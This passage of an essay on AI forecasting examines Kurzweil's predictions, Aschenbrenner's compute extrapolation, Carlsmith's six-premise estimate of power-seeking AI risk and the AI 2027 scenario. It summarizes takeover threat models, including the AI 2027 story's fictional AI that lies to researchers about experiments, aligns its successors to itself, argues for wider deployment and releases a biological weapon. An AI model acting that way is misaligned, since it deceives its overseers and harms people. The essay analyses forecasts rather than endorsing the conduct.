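Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart of great events, from the origin of the universe to the internet, in which each gap is shorter than the one before. The data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that he gathered 302 events from various timelines, looked for clusters of dates, and reduced them to 28 milestones, among them the first multicellular life, the invention of agriculture and the industrial revolution. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and he defined importance as the change an event brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone followed by another after 50 years brought twice as much change as one followed by another after 100 years.

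Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, complains that Kurzweil never checked the quality of the timelines he used. Two of the fourteen timelines Modis had collected were not independent, because the other twelve had heavily influenced them. One of the two had reached Modis without dates, which he supplied himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. One of the sources was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth timeline, the average of thirteen of the others, and wrote that he had fifteen independent sources.

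Modis raised a more damaging possibility, that a bias towards recent events could produce the whole accelerating pattern even if nothing had accelerated. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so their lists of great events cluster near the present whenever they write them. Someone had told Modis, for example, that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree.

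The chart can't be used to predict a date either. In 2005 a blogger at Washington Monthly extended its line and asked why the Singularity was 40 years away and not imminent. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis. He was right about the plot, but this means that the 2045 date depends only on the computing curves, and the cosmic history makes it seem inevitable without supporting it.

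Modis fit curves that could be extended to predict future milestones. An exponential put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022. An S-curve put the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared, and suggests that the S-curve's milestone around 2033 could be a cluster of advances that includes AI. Since Modis decides what counts as a milestone, someone else could claim that one or two had arrived. But nobody could find one every six days, so the exponential clearly failed.

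Modis prefers S-curves, but it is hard to tell from early data where an S-curve's ceiling is, and a forecaster who picks one too soon can be badly wrong. In an S-curve of the usual logistic kind, growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, so X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Modis calculates that when such a curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% above it. By the halfway point, the exponential is twice as high. In 2005, Modis concluded that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini give the current figure as about 92% and still rising. Kurzweil accepts that every such curve eventually levels off, and says that he and Modis disagree only about how long that will take.

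### Scoring the predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions about life in 2009. He scored them himself in 2010, rating 115 of 147 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if the thing was still a few years away, because he had dated his predictions by decade. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that the resulting figure of 86% correct or essentially correct is often repeated.

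Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was not satisfied with the existing ratings of Kurzweil's predictions and organised another assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the same material into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on two online forums. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted ratings. Each received the statements in a random order and rated as many as they liked, from 10 to all 172, on a five-point scale from true to false, for a total of 531 ratings. Armstrong allowed the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions and not to give vague ones the benefit of the doubt. Volunteers on another site, Youtopia, made 204 further ratings with nearly the same instructions, but could choose which statements to rate.

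| Who scored the predictions for 2009 | Correct | Partly correct or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Most of the gap comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people clipped iPods to their blouses and carried phones in their pockets, but a reader in 1999 would probably have pictured something else. Armstrong asked his volunteers to judge the predictions as a reader in 1999 would have understood them. This is the better test, because a prediction is useful only if people can understand it beforehand. His volunteers were few and self-selected, so the exact percentages deserve little trust, but Kurzweil's 86% is much too high.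 Armstrong still concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster, since such specific predictions would rarely come true by chance, but that he was very poor at assessing his own record.

None of the scores measures calibration, because Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions. Many of the predictions also depend on the same growth in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

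Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and the results were worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that the volunteers rated 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Five statements, all about virtual reality, were rejected by every volunteer who rated them. One of these was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through glasses. Much faster computers had made such devices easier to build by 2019, but most people still preferred flat screens.

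### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" (Aschenbrenner 2024). He plots "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that achieves the same result with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold increase.

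Aschenbrenner estimates that physical computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, stresses that these factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Together they make a factor of ten a year, and ten thousand over four years.

The remaining part is what he calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are training it on human feedback, having it reason step by step, and giving it tools such as web search. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* reports that Aschenbrenner values these gains at about two orders of magnitude so far, with very wide error bars. The error bars have to be wide because nobody can measure unhobbling in units of compute. The figure is an estimate of how much extra compute would have brought the same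 benefit, which varies from task to task.

Aschenbrenner turns the axis into stages by comparing OpenAI's language models with schoolchildren. According to *Retrospective Book Review*, he labels GPT-2 (2019) a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) an elementary-schooler, and GPT-4 (2023) a smart high-schooler. Going from preschooler to high-schooler took four years. Another four years of similar growth should bring another jump of the same size, which Aschenbrenner expects to result in a model that can do the work of an AI researcher.

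The calculation assumes that equal distances on the axis correspond to equal distances up the educational ladder. Three points that the forecaster labelled himself, after seeing the models, can't establish that. Even the labels for past models are doubtful. A critique in Lawfare calls the comparison of GPT-4 with a bright high-schooler the essay's first leap of faith. School levels work for people because human abilities develop together. A teenager who can write a good essay on the French Revolution can also remember what she did last week and stick to a plan for a month, whereas GPT-4 could write the essay but not carry out the plan. One reviewer thought the label fair on some measures but about five orders of magnitude too generous for long-term planning, a gap equal to five years of growth on Aschenbrenner's line.

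### The stages that no line supports

After AGI, the essay describes an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, a US government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage in the 2030s. Aschenbrenner argues for these stages rather than extrapolating them from trend lines.

The intelligence explosion is Good's argument with a date added. It would bend the trend line sharply upwards, so the steady growth of earlier years can't be evidence for it. Whether it happens depends on the returns to research effort, which Thorstad and Chalmers disagree about. The government project depends on political decisions, which growth in computing power doesn't determine. Aschenbrenner expects officials to take over once they understand the stakes, mainly to keep secrets from China, and he may be right.

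Several readers have graded the essay's predictions, using their own judgement. One checked the arithmetic in June 2025 and found that effective compute had grown roughly as predicted, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude off the trend line, or about six months ahead or behind. Another concluded in March 2026 that models had met the benchmarks but that people had not felt the shocking leap Aschenbrenner described. A third, who runs a website that tracks the essay's predictions and used an AI model for much of the research, published grades in mid-2026. The table shows these grades next to the kind of support each prediction has.

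| Prediction | Main support | Grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Trend | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | Trend | On track, exceeded |
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Label on a trend | On track |
| Models do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Label on a trend | Open |
| Open-source AI fades | Argument | Wrong |
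| US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Argument | Open |
| Intelligence explosion, 2027 to 2029 | Argument | Too early |
| Superintelligence and decisive advantage, 2030s | Argument | Too early |

The two plain trend predictions have done well. None of the four argued predictions has come true yet, though three still have time. The grade for the prediction about college graduates is less certain than it looks, because it relies partly on a score of about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and the grader had to decide that this score amounts to outpacing graduates. Aschenbrenner made the same kind of decision when he called GPT-4 a high-schooler.

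The one clear failure concerned open models, which anyone can download. Aschenbrenner expected secret algorithms to give American companies a durable lead, but the grader put the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind. One reader objected that the miss was not a clear one, because the very best models were still proprietary. The grader partly agreed and offered to reopen the question if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two model generations in a row. A gap of only a few months weakens the case for a secret government project, since secrecy would not delay rivals for long, but it does not affect the compute trend.

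The grader left the research stage open because 18 months remained and AI agents, though strong at coding, had not yet shown that they could carry out research from start to finish on their own. Whoever makes the final judgment will have to decide how much of a researcher's job a model must do without help.

### When the trend holds and the label fails

A trend can continue as predicted even if the forecaster is wrong about what its levels mean. Computing power kept growing through 2019, but the virtual-reality phone calls Kurzweil predicted never came. Conversely, his date for human-level AI gained support even though his hardware curve fell behind. An unbroken trend line therefore shows only that the measured quantity behaved as expected. To defend a stage, a forecaster also needs evidence that this quantity produces the ability in question and that the ability appears at about the level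 she marked.

Defenders of extrapolation can reasonably reply that in AI it has often been more accurate than cautious expert judgment. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. A survey of 352 AI researchers, summarized by Everitt and colleagues, gave a median date of 2061 for machines that do every task better than human workers. A later, larger survey put a similar milestone at 2047, 14 years earlier. *Retrospective Book Review* acknowledges that its author dismissed GPT-2 and then failed again to extrapolate from GPT-3, while the blogger Scott Alexander immediately recognized GPT-2 as a warning of what more scale could do. People who demanded to know exactly how a model would acquire each new skill were repeatedly slow to anticipate progress.

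This record is a good reason to expect more computation to keep bringing more ability, and to distrust predictions of a halt that don't name a cause. It gives much less support to a particular label, because someone can be right that models will improve quickly and still be years out on when they will replace researchers. People also tend to remember the trend lines that worked more than ones like Adams's, which was due to reach infinity by 2025, or the population model of 1960, which was due to do so by 2026. Forecasters can make the number easier to connect to the label by plotting performance instead of computing power, for example the length of the tasks that a model can complete. They would still have to decide what length of task makes an automated researcher, which can't be read from the trend line.

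## Stages as probabilities to multiply: Carlsmith's six premises

A trend line can show how much computing power there will be, but forecasters still have to judge what AI will do with it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021), then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 people lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. He broke the argument into steps, judged the probability of each, and multiplied the probabilities.

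The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument has six premises, and the percentage after each is the probability he gave it on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

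1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth: 65%.
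5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

By the chain rule, the probability that all six are true is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The running product is 52% after the second premise, 21% after the third and 14% after the fourth.

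Carlsmith gives reasons for most of the numbers. The second premise could fail if collections of specialised systems turn out to do most jobs well enough. He expects it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation, but he gives the third premise only 40% because developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. The fourth could fail because smaller accidents would probably come first and make people more cautious. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale is far short of humans losing control. He admits that he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

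Carlsmith's argument is a forecast in a way that Chalmers's is not, because it has a deadline and a probability. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the result. But he warned that he had worded the premises too loosely for a prediction market and that his numbers were unstable. When he used low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

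In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note does not include new probabilities for the premises, but modest changes to them can double the total. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60%, for example, brings it to about 12%.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen people to review the report and give their own numbers. It later paid for 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to do the same. Overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The table shows some of the answers as percentages, with medians for the superforecasters.

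| Premise | Thorstad | Super-forecasters | Aschenbrenner | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 75 | 80 | 25 | 65 | 77 | 85 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 0.1 | 58 | 40 | 40 | 75 | 90 |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 30 | 25 | 65 | 65 | 90 | 95 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 95 | 95 |
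| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98 | 40 | 50 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Product | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 44 | 69 |
| Own overall estimate | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 65 | over 77 |

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave APS systems only a 25% chance of being possible by 2070, but by 2024 he found AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Three of his other estimates are identical to Carlsmith's. The two may have agreed, but people who read someone else's estimate first tend to stay close to it, so the reviews are probably less independent than they look.

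The overall estimate is higher than the product in three of the columns and lower in none. For the superforecasters, some of the gap may be an artefact, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Kokotajlo and Soares may have been counting routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. But critics of the method would also expect such a gap.

### The multiple stage fallacy

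In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name "multiple stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by listing the stages it has to go through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, by the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016), quotes Yudkowsky's account of the three errors behind it: people fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones, ignore other routes to the outcome, and avoid extreme probabilities.

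Yudkowsky's main example was Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reported that Silver assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, the last of which was the party's effort to stop him. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

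The method behind the 2% forecast gives absurd results when applied to the whole field. That is a better reason to doubt the forecast than a single upset, which proves little. NECSI, a complex-systems research institute, pointed out that the other candidates faced difficulties too. If each of the 17 main Republican candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only 27%, although somebody had to be nominated. In a post-mortem quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 10% or 15% would have been a reasonable figure. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), Sam Wang agreed with Silver that the underlying problem was the lack of a real statistical model.

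Yudkowsky thought Silver's main error was in conditioning. When Silver imagined the following spring's delegate contests, he probably pictured the Trump of August 2015, not one who had already beaten expectations for months. According to Morris (2016), Silver and his team compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose campaigns four years earlier had soon faded. A Trump who got through the first few stages would no longer have resembled them. Yet in December, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts, Silver added a note to his article saying the hardest hurdles were still to come.

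### The same six stages with two totals

This error is easy to underestimate. Suppose a candidate must get through six stages, and an analyst who considers each stage on its own gives him a 50% chance at every one. Most of her doubt is about whether he is a strong campaigner, which she thinks is 25% likely. A strong campaigner would have a 95% chance at each stage, and a weak one 35%. Averaging over the two possibilities gives her 50% for each stage (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.5).

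| Stage | Chance on its own | Chance that he is strong, given his success so far | Chance of passing, given his success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 64% |
| 3 | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| 4 | 50% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 50% | 95% | 92% |
| 6 | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | | **19%** |

The analyst gets 1.6% if she treats the stages as independent, and 19%, about twelve times as much, if she correctly conditions each stage on the candidate having passed the earlier ones. Her opinion of him and of each stage taken alone is the same in both calculations. The results differ because each success is evidence that he is strong, so by the fourth stage 50% is far too low an estimate of his chance of passing.

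In his reply to Soares's review, Carlsmith suggested campaigning skill as the hidden factor. He concluded that if one factor drives most of the stages, the analyst should make it a premise and estimate it directly. In the example, she would first estimate the chance that the candidate is strong (25%), then the chance that a strong candidate would win all six stages (74%). Multiplying these gives 18%, and adding the small chance that a weak candidate gets through brings the total to 19%.

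Conditioning can also lower a probability. A trillion-dollar disaster shows that AI systems are dangerous, which is a reason to expect worse, but it might also lead governments to ban such systems before that happens. Carlsmith gives this possibility a lot of weight, which is partly why he assigns his fifth premise only a 40% chance.

### Other routes and moderate numbers

Yudkowsky acknowledged that ignoring other routes did little harm in Silver's case, since there is more or less one way to win a nomination. Ignoring them matters more for AI. Carlsmith accepted that his total is a lower bound because, for example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He thought such cases would add a percentage point or two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to another route, a gradual but permanent loss of human control, which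 a chain of stages running through a catastrophe would leave out.

Avoiding extreme probabilities is the hardest error to detect, because giving a moderate number looks modest. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares observes that a person who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about every step will drift towards 50% for each. Six steps then give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worries that it came mostly from the method.

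Carlsmith had tried to guard against this bias by adding a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. He said the agreement was only mildly reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Soares ran the same check on his own views and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was watching for the bias.

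### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so Yudkowsky can object only to the numbers people put in and to how they interpret the result. The word "fallacy" is therefore a little misleading, and it can lead people to dismiss a low estimate just because it has many stages.

Kaufman had a personal reason to object, since Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that all his probabilities had been conditional from the start, and that he could see only one realistic route to revival. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine earlier stages having happened and to take in what that would imply. His first version had also listed many kinds of "other" failure, which he gave a combined 75% chance of preventing revival.

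Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies that want to know how many people will buy something estimate the share who continue at each step of the process, and multiply. If 10% of visitors to a website put something in the basket and 40% of those pay, 4% of visitors buy. He says such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly. This is true, but the company can count how many people reached the basket and how many of them paid, so it gets a properly conditioned probability without imagining anything. A forecaster has to imagine the worlds in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, because nobody can count them.

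Some outcomes are improbable because they require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He argues that a breakdown should have as many separate steps as the claim involves, and no more. He defends at least three for his own conclusion: people build this kind of AI by 2070, making it safe is hard, and they fail to make it safe. Reasonable people can be unsure about each step for different reasons, so the charge that he padded the list is weak.

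The method also doesn't always give a tiny number. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply the probabilities of a series of events, including the construction of chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They say they made each probability conditional, and they warn against using unconditional ones. The same framework gives them about 41% for 2100, though their numbers for 2043 could still be wrong. Their 2043 figure looks far too low now that the head of Google DeepMind gives human-level AI an even chance by 2030, even though they also require enough chips and electricity to put it to wide use.

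### Listing too many alternatives

The opposite error inflates a probability by listing many ways an event could happen. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. If someone lists six ways humanity could escape catastrophe, and gives each a 50% chance of working if the previous ones fail, the chance of escape comes to 63/64, or 98%. Safety can then look almost certain just because the list is long.

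Carlsmith's appendix also restates his argument positively: humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false, which has a probability of about 95%. Carlsmith wanted to correct for people's tendency to give low probabilities to alarming statements. Soares replied that this didn't answer his criticism, because the new version negates the original argument but keeps its structure. He proposed an argument in which survival requires several conditions. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected, rightly, that people might survive without all three, so 22.5% is the probability of only one route to survival.

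People who expect catastrophe can make the same mistake. Ten routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance if the others fail, give a total of 65%. But most of the routes may fail together, for example if AI turns out to be easy to control, so the sixth should get much less than 10% if the first five have failed. Anyone who calls an outcome overdetermined, as Lifland did of the ending of AI 2027, should check that the routes to it don't all depend on the same assumption.

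### Locating disagreement

The probabilities for individual premises are more useful than their product because they show where people disagree. The superforecasters' product is about 25 times lower than Carlsmith's, but they gave higher probabilities than he did to each of the first three premises, which include that advanced AI is coming and that it will be hard to make safe. The whole difference comes from the last three, especially the fifth, to which they gave 5% and he gave 40%. They expect dangerous systems but think people will contain them. They also doubt that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, which is partly a moral question that evidence about AI can't settle.

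Soares and Carlsmith got further by discussing the fifth premise directly. Carlsmith expects serious accidents to provoke a strong response, as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did. Soares points to the Covid pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars and, he argues, did not lead the world to stop risky research on viruses. When Carlsmith described an AI that kills 50 million people before anyone stops it, Soares agreed that this might change minds, but he didn't expect it to happen. He thinks very few systems could do that much damage without also being able to take over completely. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly AI passes through that range of ability, which is a much narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity's future.

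The method works less well when two people differ a little on every premise. Soares gives each premise a higher probability than Carlsmith does, and Carlsmith suspected that a few general attitudes explained this, such as how much to trust Yudkowsky's view of the subject or how competent to expect governments to be. Two people arguing about the premises one at a time could take a long time to get to those attitudes.

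Separating the premises also makes it easier to use new evidence. AI is now measurably speeding up AI research, so 65% is too low for the first premise. Raising it to 95% without changing the others would bring Carlsmith's original total to about 7.5%. But the premises are not fully separate, and the other probabilities should probably change too, since there is less time to learn how to make APS systems safe if they arrive early. Soares said he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070.

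### When to trust the product

A product of stage probabilities deserves trust as a forecast when each probability comes from cases that reached that stage, as with the website's customers, and the forecaster has added a reasonable figure for other routes to the outcome. Without such data, the product should at least stay about the same if the forecaster regroups the stages or estimates the outcome directly. Carlsmith's total passes this weaker test when he applies it himself, but inputs he finds plausible give totals from 1% to 40%, and careful reviewers went far outside that range. His 5% fairly summarizes what he believed in 2021, but it is poor evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

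Very small products of probabilities need the most suspicion. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that a calculation gives the actual risk only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Thorstad's estimate is 0.00002%, or about one in five million. If he allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning was wrong and Carlsmith's 5% was right, his estimate would rise to about 0.05%, more than two thousand times higher. The same allowance for error would hardly change an estimate of 5%.

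## AI 2027: how the scenario was built

Kokotajlo and colleagues built AI 2027 by starting from the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next, rather than by estimating the probability of each premise in an argument for catastrophe, as Carlsmith did. They published it as a story in April 2025, along with research supplements that estimate how soon its main stages could come.

### The story and its two endings

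OpenBrain, the story's fictional company, concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research. It hopes to pull ahead of China and of its American rivals, which are three to nine months behind. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 speeds up this research by 50%. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, so it begins to merge its companies' research into one national project. By late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

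In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. Chinese spies steal the model in February. In March thousands of copies of Agent-2 help produce Agent-3, which codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because the other parts of research become bottlenecks.

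By August OpenBrain has an AI that is better at research than its best human researchers. In AI Futures Project's summary, the AI has developed its own goals and plans to align its successors to itself rather than to humans. Researchers discover that it has lied to them about experiments that could have exposed this, and the news leaks. A group of company leaders and defence officials must decide whether to go back to a less capable model, with China only a few months behind.

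In the race ending, the government deploys the AI throughout the military and the civil service, and the AI uses the rivalry with China to argue for wider deployment. Once the country has built enough robots, the AI releases a biological weapon and then colonizes space. In the slowdown ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee, which happens to use its power mostly for good. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it accepts resources in deep space in return for cooperating.

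### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, repeating this many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies, governments and AIs and decide what each would do. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

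Role-playing the scenario helps the writers find steps that don't make sense. For example, an official playing the president may refuse to do what the draft requires, so the writers have to find a better reason for the action or a different event. Role-playing is much weaker evidence of how likely the scenario is, because the organisers chose the players' starting premises.

The team wrote the racing ending first and says it wasn't aiming for any particular outcome. It added the slowdown ending later, from roughly the same premises, to show a more hopeful way things could go. In its notes to the story, AI Futures Project says that the slowdown ending was harder to write because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The stated goal of "predictive accuracy" fits the racing ending better, because a writer who knows where the story has to end will choose events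 that lead there, even if other events are more likely.

### Forecasting the superhuman coder

In March 2027, the story reaches the stage of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) specifies that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and that each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

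Their simpler method extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR had recently published a graph showing that time horizons were growing exponentially. The calculation has six steps:

1. Start from the best model of March 2025, which succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes.
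2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years, because he thought that six months of real work corresponded to about ten years on METR's tidier tasks.
3. Choose how long the time horizon takes to double. They settled on 4.5 months, between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024.
4. Decide whether the doublings will speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each would take 10% less time than the last.
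5. Add about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they have released.
6. Shorten the result, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

The more complex method, which Lifland preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on them, then adds the time needed to close a series of gaps between the benchmark and real work. The gaps include handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback, and the last is an allowance for anything the forecasters had missed. The forecasters measured each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's central estimates add up to about 43 months and Jurkovic's to about 33.

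Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated these gaps, and their estimates add up to about 75 months. They thought AI would need 18 months to learn to work without automatic feedback and 11 months to handle large codebases, while Lifland estimated six and three. The table shows the resulting median dates for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges.

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
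|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

To get their overall forecast, the FutureSearch forecasters added about a year to the model's date. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and AI companies might stumble or prioritize something else. The forecasters' median is six years later than the story's date because they put different numbers into the same list of gaps. In 2025 there was little data to show whose numbers were better. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

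A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* doubted the list of gaps, since people who list what AI still lacks usually discover more once it has closed the first ones. The reply was that solving earlier benchmarks was more clearly far from enough for superhuman coding, with the concession that people had once thought about chess what others now think about coding. Lifland allowed five and a half months for gaps missing from the list, while FutureSearch allowed nearly fifteen, which seems wiser given the history.

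### Why the story is set in 2027

The year 2027 dates from an earlier stage of the project, and none of the overall medians in the table matches it. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2024, when the team started the first draft. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, largely because he had come to accept the argument about gaps. At publication, Lifland's median was 2031, and 2027 was only the team's modal year.

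The team had fixed the story's sequence of events before it finished adjusting the forecasts, so the story's date did not come from the supplements. AI Futures Project says the timelines supplement justifies only the claim that a superhuman coder by 2027 is plausible.

Many readers understandably took 2027 for the median. The story moves month by month towards one date, with no probability attached, and the writers called it their best guess. Readers who assumed a symmetrical spread of dates would also expect the mode and the median to coincide. Until November 2025 the story mentioned the later medians only in a footnote, and the team has since acknowledged that it did not report them very prominently.

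The team published its medians in the timelines supplement from the start, so it did not invent them as an excuse when progress turned out slower. A reader who took the story as a median forecast would have thought there was an even chance of a superhuman coder by 2027, but Lifland's median was 2030.

### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the timelines model after working through its code. The most serious objection concerned the curve in step 4, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The first n doublings together take

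4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. If the first doubling starts in March 2025, infinitely many doublings finish by December 2028. The table compares this with a constant doubling time, starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes and counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
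|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29 months |
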